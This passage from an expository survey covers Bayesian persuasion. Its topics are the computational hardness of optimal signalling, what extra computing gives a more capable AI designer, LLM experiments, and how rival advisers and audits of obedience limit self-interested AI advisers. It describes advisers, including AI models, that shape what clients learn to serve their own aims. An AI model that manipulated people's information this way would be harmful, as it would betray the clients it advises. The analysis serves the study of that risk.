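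A designer who knows which nine states are valuable assigns one receiver to each and earns 9/82, or about 0.11. A blind designer can cover nine states at most, and on average only one of them is valuable, so it earns about 0.012. The blind scheme therefore earns at most 1/9 of the optimum for at least one choice of the nine valuable states. With m states, every blind scheme earns at most about 1/√m of the optimum in some cases.

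Again, a designer who looks at the objective solves this case immediately. But deciding where to use each receiver can be hard even for a designer who knows the objective, and more computing power can help with that. Dughmi and Xu prove the hardness from the auction problem behind the earlier result. Each good again becomes a receiver, but each bidder now becomes a harmful state, in which the designer's objective is that bidder's value. One further state makes each receiver willing to act in one harmful state, or in fractions of several that add up to one. Dividing a receiver among the states is then the same as allocating a good among the bidders, so the auction's limit of 1 − 1/e also applies to finding the best scheme with independent recommendations.

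### Bounding the gain without finding the optimum

A less capable designer can often show that a more capable one would gain little in a given case. Suppose four bloggers each reach two of four districts arranged in a ring, so that every district has two bloggers. A company wants to reach as many districts as possible. Its product is good with probability 0.2, and a blogger gains 1 by recommending a good product and loses 1 by recommending a bad one. The company can therefore get each blogger to recommend a bad product with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

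The objective-blind scheme reaches all four districts when the product is good. When it is bad, both of a district's bloggers stay silent with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so the company reaches 4 × 7/16 = 1.75 districts on average. The scheme's value is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 2.2.

Ignoring the overlap between bloggers gives an upper bound. Four bloggers who each reach two districts with probability 1/4 can't reach more than two districts on average, so no private scheme is worth more than 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. Picking one blogger at random when the product is bad achieves this bound. The company could gain at most 0.2, or about 8 percent of the optimum, well below the 37 percent that the general theorem allows. The gain is small because the bloggers are hard to persuade, so two of them rarely reach the same district by chance.

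The value of the best private scheme is an upper bound on the value of any public scheme, because a designer with private channels can send everyone the same message. This bound is easy to compute when the objective is additive. For the octahedron it is 59/144, or about 0.41. A weak designer who announces the exact state gets 1/6, so the gain over that designer is at most about 0.24. The best public scheme is worth 1/3, so the true gain is 1/6.

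### Why hardness theorems apply to machines

A language model that answers within a polynomial number of steps runs a polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardness theorems apply to it.

A very long training run might store hints in a network's weights that help with every instance of a given size, and theorems about ordinary algorithms don't rule this out. But if networks of polynomial size could solve NP-hard problems this way, the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most computer scientists think unlikely. Quantum computers offer limited help, since the standard quantum search method reduces 2ⁿ trials to roughly 2^(n/2), which still grows exponentially.

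However, the theorems describe what happens as groups grow without limit. A designer with a large computer may still gain an advantage by spending exponential time on a group of moderate size.

### What a million times more computing buys

Suppose the weaker designer can run 2³⁶ steps, or about 69 billion, and the stronger one can run a million times as many. A million is close to 2²⁰, so the stronger designer can run about 2⁵⁶ steps.

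| Steps needed for n receivers | Largest group for the weaker designer | Largest group for the stronger designer |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 36 | 56 |
| n^(log₂ n) | 64 | 179 |
| n¹⁰ | 12 | 48 |
| n³ | 4,096 | about 410,000 |

The second row follows from writing n^(log₂ n) as 2 to the power (log₂ n)². For n = 64 this is 2³⁶. With a million times as many steps, the stronger designer can raise the exponent from 36 to about 56, which gives n = 2^√56, or about 179. In the last row, the same increase lets the designer handle a hundred times as many receivers, because 100³ is a million. The row for n¹⁰ shows that a polynomial algorithm can be less practical than an exponential one for small groups.

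When finding an exact optimum takes 2ⁿ steps for n receivers, the million-fold advantage raises the largest group a designer can solve from 36 receivers to 56.

When a group is too large to solve exactly, the designers can split it into smaller groups. With 504 receivers, a public signal and an additive objective, the weaker designer can divide the receivers into 14 groups of 36, find the best public scheme for each group alone, and use the most valuable one. This guarantees at least 1/14 of the optimal payoff, because that payoff is the sum of contributions from the 14 groups. The stronger designer needs only nine groups of 56, so it can guarantee at least 1/9. A million times more computing therefore raises the guarantee from about 7 percent of the optimum to 11 percent.

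This arithmetic concerns guarantees from exhaustive methods. It would underestimate a designer who has found a way to avoid most of the search.

### Better heuristics

A heuristic is a method that often works well but comes with no useful guarantee. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a designer with better heuristics may do much better on ordinary instances. But a weak designer can also do much better through improvements to its method that take little effort.

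Suppose 20 clients with the colouring payoffs are split into two camps of ten. Each client has one counterpart in the other camp and is linked to everyone else in that camp. The best public scheme announces which camp the state belongs to, and half of the clients then act. The greedy colouring method takes the clients in some order, and if every client comes right before or after their counterpart, it puts each pair in a separate group. Each announcement then persuades only two clients, so the value is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

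The stronger designer's apparent five-fold advantage here disappears if the weaker designer runs the greedy method a few times in random orders. Each run finds the two camps unless the first client's counterpart comes before everyone else in the first client's own camp, which has probability 1/10. With three runs, the probability of finding the camps at least once is 99.9 percent.

If the planted clique conjecture is true, every fast method fails on certain random families of zero-sum games. So the gain from heuristics depends on where the instances come from, and an estimate based on one source may not apply to another.

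### Better algorithms

A designer can gain more from discovering a new algorithm than from having more hardware. If an exact method needed 1.3ⁿ steps for n receivers instead of 2ⁿ, the weaker designer's 69 billion steps would be enough for 95 receivers. With the old method, a million times more hardware would be enough for only 56.

The theorems show where such discoveries could matter. For private submodular objectives, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the optimum, so a new one could help only on particular kinds of instance. Hierarchies leave more room for improvement. With three levels and a supermodular objective, Zabarnyi's algorithm guarantees a third of the optimum, but the hardness theorem rules out only an FPTAS. A fast algorithm that always comes within 1 percent of the optimum might still exist, and an AI system that found it could nearly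 triple the guarantee on the same computer. For submodular objectives in hierarchies, the known guarantee is 21 percent, and Babichenko and Barman's theorem sets the limit at 63 percent.

This kind of advantage lasts only while the algorithm is secret. Once it is public, the weaker designer can run it too.

### Knowledge of hidden structure

Dughmi and Xu's proof also shows how valuable the right piece of knowledge can be. A designer who already has a colouring, like the sales manager who knows which customers have compatible needs, can use it immediately, however hard it would be to find. By the definition above, this is a gain from knowledge, because the weaker designer could do the same if it had the colouring.

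Hidden structure may also be easy to find. Suppose 3,000 clients fall into three secret groups of 1,000. Clients in the same group are never linked, and each pair from different groups is linked independently with probability 1/2. Two clients in the same group have about 500 neighbours in common, a quarter of the 2,000 clients outside their group. Two clients in different groups have about 250, all from the third group. These counts rarely differ from their averages by more than 100, so a weak designer can recover the groups by counting common neighbours.

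Public signals gradually reveal even a well-hidden structure. Each announcement of a colour shows which receivers belong together. With nine equally likely colours, an onlooker needs about 25 announcements on average to see them all, and can then use the colouring without having searched for it. The more capable designer's advantage lasts longer if the payoffs change before the onlooker has seen all the groups.

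### Experiments with AI systems as designers

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment at scale that gives a stronger and a weaker AI designer the same many-receiver problem and compares both with the optimum, so the size of the gain in practice is unknown. General benchmark scores in mathematics or programming don't measure how far a standard algorithm falls below the optimum in a signalling problem, or how much of that shortfall a more capable designer would recover.

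*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) is the closest measured case of a learned designer. Agents report private facts to a neural network, much as drivers give a routing app their destinations, and the network publicly recommends a complete plan of behaviour to each agent. Its training rewards total welfare and penalises agents' incentives to lie, disobey or opt out.

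Guresti and colleagues tested the network on a lane-changing game with 15 and 30 drivers and on two congestion games with ten agents. The baselines were three standard reinforcement learning methods that maximise welfare and ignore these incentives. In the lane-changing game, adding the incentive penalties usually also raised welfare, with one baseline as an exception. In the congestion games, welfare results were mixed, but the network gave agents less reason to lie, disobey or opt out. In two simpler two-player games, the baselines achieved higher welfare. Guresti and colleagues suspect that the penalties made the network explore more widely during training.

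A learned designer can handle 30 agents, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a more capable designer gains. The agents have the private information, the designer wants what is best for the group, and the experiment doesn't compare the result with the optimum. The network also learns how the other agents should punish anyone who opts out, so part of the designer's influence comes from threats.

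Earlier work supplied methods for this kind of training. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended obedience constraints to a designer who signals to learning agents over time. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) turned the search for an optimal scheme into a zero-sum game that standard learning software can play, with any number of receivers. Its demonstration with deep reinforcement learning used an auction.

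Recent experiments with groups of language models test the receivers instead. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of the same model. The disclosure policy told the agents either only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, or every exact figure. With full disclosure, the gains from trade fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7.

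The researchers chose these policies themselves, and a designer could find the better one by trying both on the 30 test markets. Achieving the 30-point difference therefore required no sophisticated search. The best policy also depended on the receiver. When two agents traded goods, exact figures lowered the total gains for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum but raised them for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1 to 85.6 percent. Knowing which model it faces gives a designer an advantage.

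In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied whose past actions each of ten identical agents could see. In 1,080 runs of six games, more visibility tended to help or make no difference when individual and group interests were broadly aligned, and to do harm when agents could free-ride or crowd one another out. With 40 links, their arrangement mattered mainly in the games with free-riding or crowding. The worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

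A stronger designer could search many networks that Ilami and Heydari did not test. They compared only four structured arrangements, out of about 10²³ possible networks with 30 links. At a million networks per second, checking them all would take about three billion years, or about 3,000 years with a million times more computing. In practice each check is far slower, because a single run takes about 200 calls to a language model. Nobody knows whether the best network is much better than the best of the four.

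Most experiments with a language model as the persuader have used one receiver. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 settings with known theoretical answers. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough to be used in the main experiment. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models came closer to the theory's predictions when choosing what to disclose. It also notes that language models in the receiver's role don't update their beliefs perfectly. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), one type of receiver is a model prompted to apply Bayes's rule and always choose its best action.

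With one receiver, two actions and a few states, the optimal scheme is easy to compute, so a test of this case can show that a designer is competent but not that it has an advantage over a modest one. The missing experiment would use many receivers and a public signal. The experimenter would hide groups that simple counting can't find, and would therefore know a good scheme in advance. The weaker designer should have standard software and be able to restart its heuristics, and both designers' schemes should pass the same obedience test. In a second round, the experimenter would tell the weaker designer what the hidden groups are, to measure how much of any gain came from finding them.

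## What receivers gain or lose, and what competing advisers change

Without externalities, a receiver who follows an obedient scheme does at least as well on average as she would with no adviser. Let r be the action she would choose on the prior alone. Whatever the adviser recommends, obedience means that following it is at least as good for her as choosing r, given what the recommendation reveals. Averaging over all recommendations gives

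expected payoff from following the scheme ≥ expected payoff from always choosing r.

The right side is her payoff without the adviser. The argument covers public and private signals and any number of actions. If she tolerates a loss of ε after each signal, her payoff can fall at most ε below what she would get without the adviser.

The guarantee holds only on average, so the receiver may still do worse in particular states. It also assumes that her prior is correct and that she would have had no other information without the adviser. A client who cancels a second source of information because she has an adviser may end up worse off.

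A designer's optimal signal may leave receivers no better off than they would be with no signal. The judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without the prosecutor's test, but she would always be right under full disclosure. The four farmers who read the seed company's forecast also gain nothing from it. The table gives their average payoffs.

| Farmer | No forecast | Forecast that maximises expected sales | Forecast that maximises the chance of three buyers | Full disclosure |
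|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Farmer A gains 0.2 when the company needs three buyers, because the company then sometimes reveals a dry season and she avoids a bad purchase. This gain is a side effect of the company pursuing its own objective.

### How much a receiver can gain

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos limit the size of such by-products. A client has to answer n yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of n repairs is necessary, and wants as many right answers as possible. The adviser knows the true answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the answer to question i is yes with probability pᵢ, the client can get

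R₀ = Σᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

right answers on average without the adviser. Yachbes and Tardos prove that an adviser who uses an optimal scheme leaves her with at most (n + R₀)/2. The adviser therefore removes at most half of the mistakes she would otherwise make. Since R₀ is at least n/2, her payoff is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The proof is short.

1. For each question, count one point if the client is right and one if she says yes. The total is at most 2 if the true answer is yes and at most 1 if it is no. So if R is the average number of right answers and S the average number of yeses, R + S is at most Σᵢ (1 + pᵢ).
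2. The adviser can draw a second, fictitious list of answers from the prior and announce both lists without saying which is real. The client thinks each is equally likely to be real, so she is willing to say yes wherever at least one list has a yes. For question i, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − pᵢ².
3. An optimal scheme gets at least as many yeses, so R is at most Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ + pᵢ²). Each term is at most halfway between max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) and 1, which gives the bound.

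The first step also shows that each additional yes lowers the maximum number of right answers by one. With 100 independent questions, each with a 0.4 probability that the right answer is yes, the two-list scheme gets 64 yeses and leaves the client with 76 right answers. The best scheme for the designer gets 80 yeses and leaves her with 60, the same as without the adviser. A designer who finds a scheme that gets more yeses can therefore take away all the client's gains from the earlier one, but can't leave her worse off than she would be without an adviser.

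When the questions are independent, the client never gains from an optimal adviser, because the adviser can treat each question as a separate prosecutor-and-judge problem. When they are nearly independent, so that every list of answers is at least 1 − η times as likely as under independence, the client gains at most ηn right answers.

Correlation can help the client because one message covers all the questions, and an exaggeration about one may reveal the answers to others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six questions, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no.

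| Recommended answers | True answers behind the recommendation, with probabilities | Right answers in each case |
|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 (0.1), 100110 (0.1) | 5, 5 |
| 011111 | 001000 (0.2), 010111 (0.2) | 2, 5 |
| 111011 | 100011 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 4 |
| 111111 | 010111 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 3 |

The adviser gets five yeses on average, and a solution to the dual program proves that no scheme gets more. The client averages 3.9 right answers, compared with 3.1 on the prior alone, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. If the six answers had the same individual probabilities but were independent, the adviser would get 5.8 yeses and the client 3.1 right answers. The best possible bound is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

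The figure of 3/2 is an upper limit on the client's benefit, and she may gain nothing. The model also simplifies by assuming that the adviser sees every answer and values every yes equally, and that all mistakes are equally bad for the client. An unnecessary brain operation would count the same as an unnecessary blood test. Yachbes and Tardos leave the cases of several advisers and of advisers who see only part of the state to future work.

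### Why the guarantee fails with externalities

Without externalities, a receiver who ignores her adviser gets the payoff from acting on her prior alone. If there are externalities, her payoff also depends on the other receivers, who still follow the advice. Obedience then means she cannot gain by deviating alone, but it does not determine whether she is better off than she would be with no adviser.

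Every receiver can lose, as in the drug committee example described by Shaki and colleagues. Without a trial, the committee rejects the drug, and all five members get 0. Under the company's best public scheme, the committee approves the drug 40 percent of the time, and each member expects −1/2 when it does. No member can do better by switching to no, because the drug would still pass, leaving a senior member with an expected −11/8 and a junior member with −1/2. The scheme is therefore obedient, but it lowers every member's average payoff from 0 to 0.4 × (−1/2) = −0.2. Under full disclosure, the committee would approve only a safe drug, and each member would get 0.25.

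This loss disappears if pairs of members can vote no together, because the company then has to raise the committee's belief to 3/4, where approval is worth 0 to everyone. Members who can reject advice together may therefore avoid losses that they can't avoid individually.

The company harms the committee by withholding facts, but telling people the truth can also harm everyone. In the example by Griesbach and colleagues with nonlinear delays, telling drivers which road is better lengthens everyone's trip from 45 minutes to an hour. If only one driver ignores the report, that driver's trip still takes an hour.

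*Relational Communication* (2019) cites Bergemann and Morris's explanation that more information adds conditions an equilibrium must meet, so it can eliminate good outcomes. Uninformed drivers only have to be content with their road on average, so an even split is stable. Once they know the state, they have to be content in each state, so those on the slower road switch.

An adviser can also harm someone through what it tells others. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), Ann wants her action to match both the true state and Bob's action, while Bob also wants to match Carol. If Bob and Carol see the same signal, Bob may follow it to stay close to Carol and move further from the true state. Ann can then be worse off, even though she sees the signal too.

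Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, unless one restricts in advance how the game may change, generically every game can have a negative marginal value of information, meaning that more information can hurt a player. However, *Signaling in Quasipolynomial time* (2014) cites a proof by Lehrer and colleagues that additional information improves players' payoffs when they all have identical payoffs in every outcome. In games without such a guarantee, an auditor has to check obedience and also work out what would happen without the adviser.

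### Two advisers with opposite aims

Suppose a defence lawyer, who gets 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction, can commission a second test in the prosecutor's case. Both sides commit to their tests at the same time, and the results are independent given the truth.

Either side can reveal the truth on its own, which leads to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor can therefore secure a payoff of at least 0.3 and the defence at least 0.7. Their payoffs always add up to 1, so in equilibrium they get exactly these amounts. Suppose the defence's test sometimes left the judge in doubt. The prosecutor could then choose a test that returns g for every guilty defendant and, very rarely, for an innocent one. A judge in doubt would convict after g, so convictions would exceed 30 percent, which contradicts equilibrium. The defence's test must therefore remove all doubt and, by the same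 reasoning, so must the prosecutor's. The judge is now always right, instead of 70 percent of the time.

This result does not extend to every pair of opponents. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ravindran and Cui's proof of full revelation for advisers with exactly opposed interests under a technical condition. In a standard model, that condition can hold only if the receiver has a different best action in every state.

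### The convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues give a condition that does not require direct opposition. Let u(a, θ) be the client's payoff from action a in state θ, and let Uᵢ(a, θ) be adviser i's payoff, all between 0 and 1. The condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε for every action a and state θ.

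Geometrically, the client's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the advisers' payoff functions, after a constant shift. No single adviser's payoff function has to be close to the client's.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug or minus 0.2 if she prescribes the rival's. The average of the two payoffs is exactly the patient's benefit, so ε is 0.

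Under this condition, the client's payoff in every equilibrium is at least V* − 2ε, where V* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser. The theorem assumes that the client knows how each adviser behaves and that all advisers have the same information. It also assumes that the client would make the same decisions no matter which single adviser switched to the aligned adviser's policy. This holds if that policy reveals her best action given everyone's information. The proof compares the equilibrium with the outcome of such a switch.

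1. After the switch, the client gets at least V*, since she can ignore the other advisers.
2. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching. So the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is at least as high in equilibrium as after the switch.
3. This weighted average differs from the client's payoff by the constant c and an error of at most ε. If V is her equilibrium payoff, then V + ε ≥ V* − ε.

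A bias that all advisers share weakens the protection. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.2 when the doctor prescribes any drug instead of none. The average payoff now overstates the value of drugs by 0.2, the best choice of c leaves ε = 0.1, and the client may lose up to 0.2. A third company with the same bias would not help. The condition also gives no useful guarantee in the courtroom case. Both lawyers care only about the verdict, so the smallest possible ε is 1/2 and the bound is 0. The direct opposition between the lawyers protects the judge in that case.

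Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of AI judgements approximate a target. They had one language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 reworded versions of a prompt. The target was the same model's ratings under the original prompt. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was average human ratings, the reduction was about 71 percent. An unweighted average of the film ratings, however, did worse than the best single version.

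These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The theorem limits the largest error over all actions and states, whereas the experiments measure average error. Rewording a prompt also produces scattered errors that tend to cancel out, but companies that all profit from longer conversations or more purchases would err in the same direction.

A client can also protect herself by trying all the advisers and then hiring the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove the same bound of V* − 2ε for this case, without the assumption about identical decisions. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) studies a receiver who consults only one of several competitors. In every equilibrium of its model, she learns everything relevant to her payoff, even with two advisers. The model assumes instead that advisers are unsure of one another's aims and that each may turn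 out to be fully aligned with her.

### Whether hardness weakens the protection

A lone adviser can find its best way of signaling to a client by solving a linear program, but the problem is harder when the same client has a second adviser. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that finding an adviser's best reply to a single rival is NP-hard, even allowing an additive error of 1/m⁶, where m is the number of states.

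An adviser with a rival faces the same difficulty as the designer of a public signal. Each signal from the rival gives the client a different belief, and the adviser doesn't know which signal she will see. It has to choose one scheme that works for all these beliefs, as a public signal has to work for many receivers. Hossain and colleagues also show that finding an equilibrium is in general at least as hard as finding one in ordinary two-player games, for which nobody knows a fast method.

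If the client has a single best action in each state, one equilibrium is easy to find: all the advisers reveal that action, and none of them can change the client's decision alone. They can also split the information, so that with 1,000 actions and four advisers, ten different signals each are enough. But advisers may not choose this equilibrium. Using neural networks, Hossain and colleagues found approximate local equilibria that were better for the advisers than full revelation.

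The hardness result barely weakens the convex-hull guarantee, because the proof requires only that no adviser would gain by switching to the aligned policy, not that any adviser finds a best reply. When that policy is full disclosure, an adviser can evaluate the switch without searching for a clever scheme. If advisers overlook gains of up to δ from disclosure, the same proof guarantees the client at least V* − 2ε − δ. A rival with little computing power can therefore restrain a far more capable adviser if the rival knows the same facts and would benefit from disclosing them.

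Hardness could still matter if advisers keep revising their schemes and never settle, because at any given time there might be an adviser who would gain a lot from disclosure but has not tried it. The guarantee also covers only advisers who act separately, so it gives no protection against a cartel.

### When rivals help less

Advisers often know different things. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, and buys at most one. If both products seem equally good, she picks seller A with probability p. Honest reporting is an equilibrium exactly when

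p × Pr(both good) ≥ Pr(only A good) and (1 − p) × Pr(both good) ≥ Pr(only B good).

A seller who exaggerates leaves the buyer in doubt and so loses the sale whenever the rival's product is certainly good. This deters exaggeration only if both products are good often enough. If all four combinations are equally likely and p = 1/2, the condition fails because 1/8 is less than 1/4. Seller A can then make the sale with probability 1/2 by always claiming its product is good, compared with 3/8 if it is honest. With B still honest, the buyer's average payoff falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

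The buyer can restore honesty by committing to a purchasing rule in advance. For example, she can buy from A with probability p × Pr(both good) + Pr(only A good), using her beliefs after the reports, and treat B likewise. Her beliefs average out to the prior, so A's chance of a sale is 3/8 whatever it reports. This leaves A indifferent between honesty and exaggeration, however, and dishonest equilibria remain. Teja and colleagues also allow stricter rules, such as buying only when she is certain about both products. A seller who exaggerates then loses sales, but the buyer has to refuse some purchases that look worthwhile at the time.

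Advisers may also lie outright. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies news sources that lose more from larger lies, for example through damage to their reputation. The paper finds that adding a source with the opposite bias helps the receiver if the new source's penalty for lying is large enough. Otherwise, the second source can introduce new distortions. A very sceptical receiver may learn more from one source than from two. Better decisions by the receiver can also lower total welfare, which includes the sources' payoffs.

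A rival may choose to stay silent. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026) model advisers who must tell the truth but choose how often to report. Suppose an investor tracks a market that switches between good and bad phases at a rate of one per week in each direction. She earns 0.6 per week while she correctly believes the phase is bad and 0.4 while she correctly believes it is good. With no reports, she always assumes it is bad and averages 0.3 per week. One analyst wants her to believe the phase is good, and a rival wants her to believe it is bad. A budget caps the sum of each analyst's weekly reporting rates in the two phases.

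The first analyst has to report some bad phases, or the investor will ignore all reports. If the rival reports a few bad phases too, the first analyst can report fewer of them and more good ones. The rival therefore either stays silent or uses its whole budget to report bad phases. By Gundogan and Bastopcu's formulas, if the first analyst has a budget of 2, a rival with a budget of 0.6 stays silent and the investor still averages 0.3. A rival with a budget of 2 reports bad phases and raises her average to 0.375, compared with 0.5 if she always knew the phase.

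## How to check obedience when the scheme is too large to write down

An adviser with 30 clients may use a scheme with more than a billion probabilities in each state, which is too many to list. An auditor is more likely to get a program or a file of past recommendations. The table shows what an auditor can check with each when receivers do not affect one another.

| What the auditor has | Private signals | Public signals |
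|---|---|---|
| Each receiver's chance of hearing "act" in each state | Exact check | Check on average over all announcements |
| A program to run | Check up to a small error | The same average, and any announcement that recurs often |
| Past signals, with the states revealed later | Check up to a small error, but slowly | The same average, and any announcement that recurs often |
| Past signals without the states | No check | No check |

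In the calculations below, a receiver's gain from acting, uᵢ(θ), lies between −1 and 1.

### Private signals need one sum per recommendation

Written out in full, receiver i's obedience sum covers every set S that contains her. Her gain uᵢ(θ) is the same for all these sets, so the sum depends only on xᵢ(θ), her total chance of hearing "act" in state θ:

Σ_θ Σ_{S containing i} λ(θ) φ(θ, S) uᵢ(θ) = Σ_θ λ(θ) uᵢ(θ) xᵢ(θ).

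With 30 receivers, the inner sum on the left has about 537 million terms, but the auditor needs only the total. If there are two states, two totals per receiver are enough, and the auditor can use the same two to check "don't act".

Some compact schemes give the probabilities xᵢ(θ) directly. If the designer draws each recommendation independently, these probabilities fully describe the scheme. If the designer picks at random from a list of profiles, as in Dughmi and Xu's method for submodular objectives, xᵢ(θ) is the share of profiles that tell receiver i to act. Finding that share only requires counting, though the count is long when the list has 65 million profiles.

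The check assumes that each receiver sees only their own signal. Haghtalab and colleagues showed how badly a leak can damage a scheme that passes the check. To allow for one leaked signal, the auditor needs the probability of each combination of recommendations for every pair of receivers, or 435 pairs for 30 receivers. Each further leak requires larger groups, and if every signal leaks, the auditor needs the full table.

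### A record of signals and states

An auditor who knows neither the prior nor the scheme can still estimate a receiver's obedience sums if there is a record of that receiver's signal and the state in each round.

In each round, receiver i's first score is uᵢ(θ) if she heard "act" and 0 if she did not. Its expected value equals the obedience sum for "act". Her second score is −uᵢ(θ) if she heard "don't act" and 0 otherwise, and its expected value equals the obedience sum for "don't act". Obedience requires both expected values to be at least 0.

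The number of rounds needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. (The sample sizes here are direct applications of it, not results from a published study of audits.)

1. Take N independent scores that all lie in an interval of width w. The probability that their average exceeds the expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2Nε²/w²).
2. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so w = 2 and the bound is exp(−Nε²/2).
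3. The auditor wants to avoid overestimating either of two sums. The probability of an error in at least one is at most 2 exp(−Nε²/2).
4. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk δ gives N = (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

For an error of 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, N is 800 × ln 200, or 4,239 rounds. To check n receivers from the same rounds, the auditor adds up the error probabilities for 2n sums, which replaces 2/δ with 2n/δ. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* combines the same two steps to control errors for all receivers and actions in its design algorithm. N rises only to 9,765 for 1,000 receivers and to about 15,300 for a million. Greater precision increases N much more, since an error of 0.005 requires 100 times as many rounds as an error of 0.05.

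A client who gets one recommendation a day would need more than eleven years to collect 4,239 of them, and the scheme and the prior would have to stay the same throughout. The record may also have gaps that more rounds do not fill. For example, a patient who follows the advice to skip an operation may never learn whether she needed it, and then nobody can compute the score for "don't act".

### Why the best schemes are hard to confirm

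A designer's optimal scheme usually leaves some receivers exactly indifferent, just as the prosecutor's scheme leaves the judge indifferent. The true obedience sum for those receivers is then 0, and a sample average falls below 0 about half the time, however large the sample. An auditor who required a non-negative average would therefore reject many obedient schemes.

The auditor can instead accept any average of at least −0.05. With 4,239 rounds, an obedient scheme passes with probability at least 99 percent. But a scheme with a true sum of −0.09 might also pass, so passing shows only that the sum is probably at least −0.1. More data reduces this margin of error but cannot eliminate it.

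Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give an example in which a small change to the scheme turns obedience into disobedience. A seller has good apples with probability 1/3 and bad ones otherwise. A buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one. If the seller calls every good apple and 49.9 percent of bad ones "probably good", the buyer should buy when she gets that signal, but at 50.1 percent she should refuse. The obedience sums are about +0.0007 and −0.0007. By Hoeffding's inequality, 21 million apples are enough to tell the two schemes apart with 99 percent confidence, and a sharper approximation gives about 8 million.

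Knowing the scheme exactly does not help if the prior is slightly wrong. Yang and Zhang note that a buyer who thinks 32 percent of apples are good, instead of a third, would refuse even at 49.9 percent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) shows that two almost identical priors can require different schemes, so designers who know the prior only from samples face the same obstacle.

A designer can make its scheme's obedience easier to confirm by accepting a lower payoff. If the prosecutor lowers the chance of a false g from 3/7 to 2/7, the conviction rate falls from 60 to 50 percent and the judge's obedience sum rises from 0 to 0.1. The average over 4,239 cases will almost certainly be above 0.05, and the auditor can then conclude that the sum is positive and the scheme is exactly obedient.

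### Rare recommendations

The scores measure the average loss per round, so they test only the laxer standard of ε-obedience, which a harmful recommendation can meet if it is rare enough. To test the stricter standard, the auditor can restrict the check to rounds in which a given recommendation occurred. The same formula then gives the number of occurrences needed, not the number of rounds. If the recommendation occurs in 1 percent of rounds, 4,239 occurrences take about 424,000 rounds.

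An auditor does not always need such precision. If an adviser tells a client in 1 percent of rounds to sell her house, and following this advice always gives her the maximum loss of 1, the auditor could tell from a handful of occurrences that the advice is bad. The auditor needs the full sample when the recommendation is sometimes good and sometimes bad, and may be slightly unfavourable on balance.

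### When the scheme is a program

With a program, the auditor can generate in minutes a record that would take a client years to collect. The auditor can also enter rare states as inputs instead of waiting for them to occur. Each run gives 0 or 1, so w is 1 instead of 2, and 1,060 runs in state θ are enough to estimate one probability xᵢ(θ) to within 0.05 with 99 percent confidence.

Exact checking, however, can be intractable. If a program uses random bits, some combinations of those bits produce a recommendation that receiver i act and others do not, so computing xᵢ(θ) exactly means counting the combinations that do. The following argument shows the difficulty by a textbook reduction, though there seems to be no published version for signalling schemes.

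Suppose there are two equally likely states and one receiver, who gains g by acting in the good state and loses 1 by acting in the bad one. In the good state, the program always recommends acting. In the bad state, it draws three random bits a, b and c, and recommends acting if the formula "(a or b) and not c" is true. If the formula is true for k of the eight combinations, obedience requires g/2 − k/16 ≥ 0, or g ≥ k/8.

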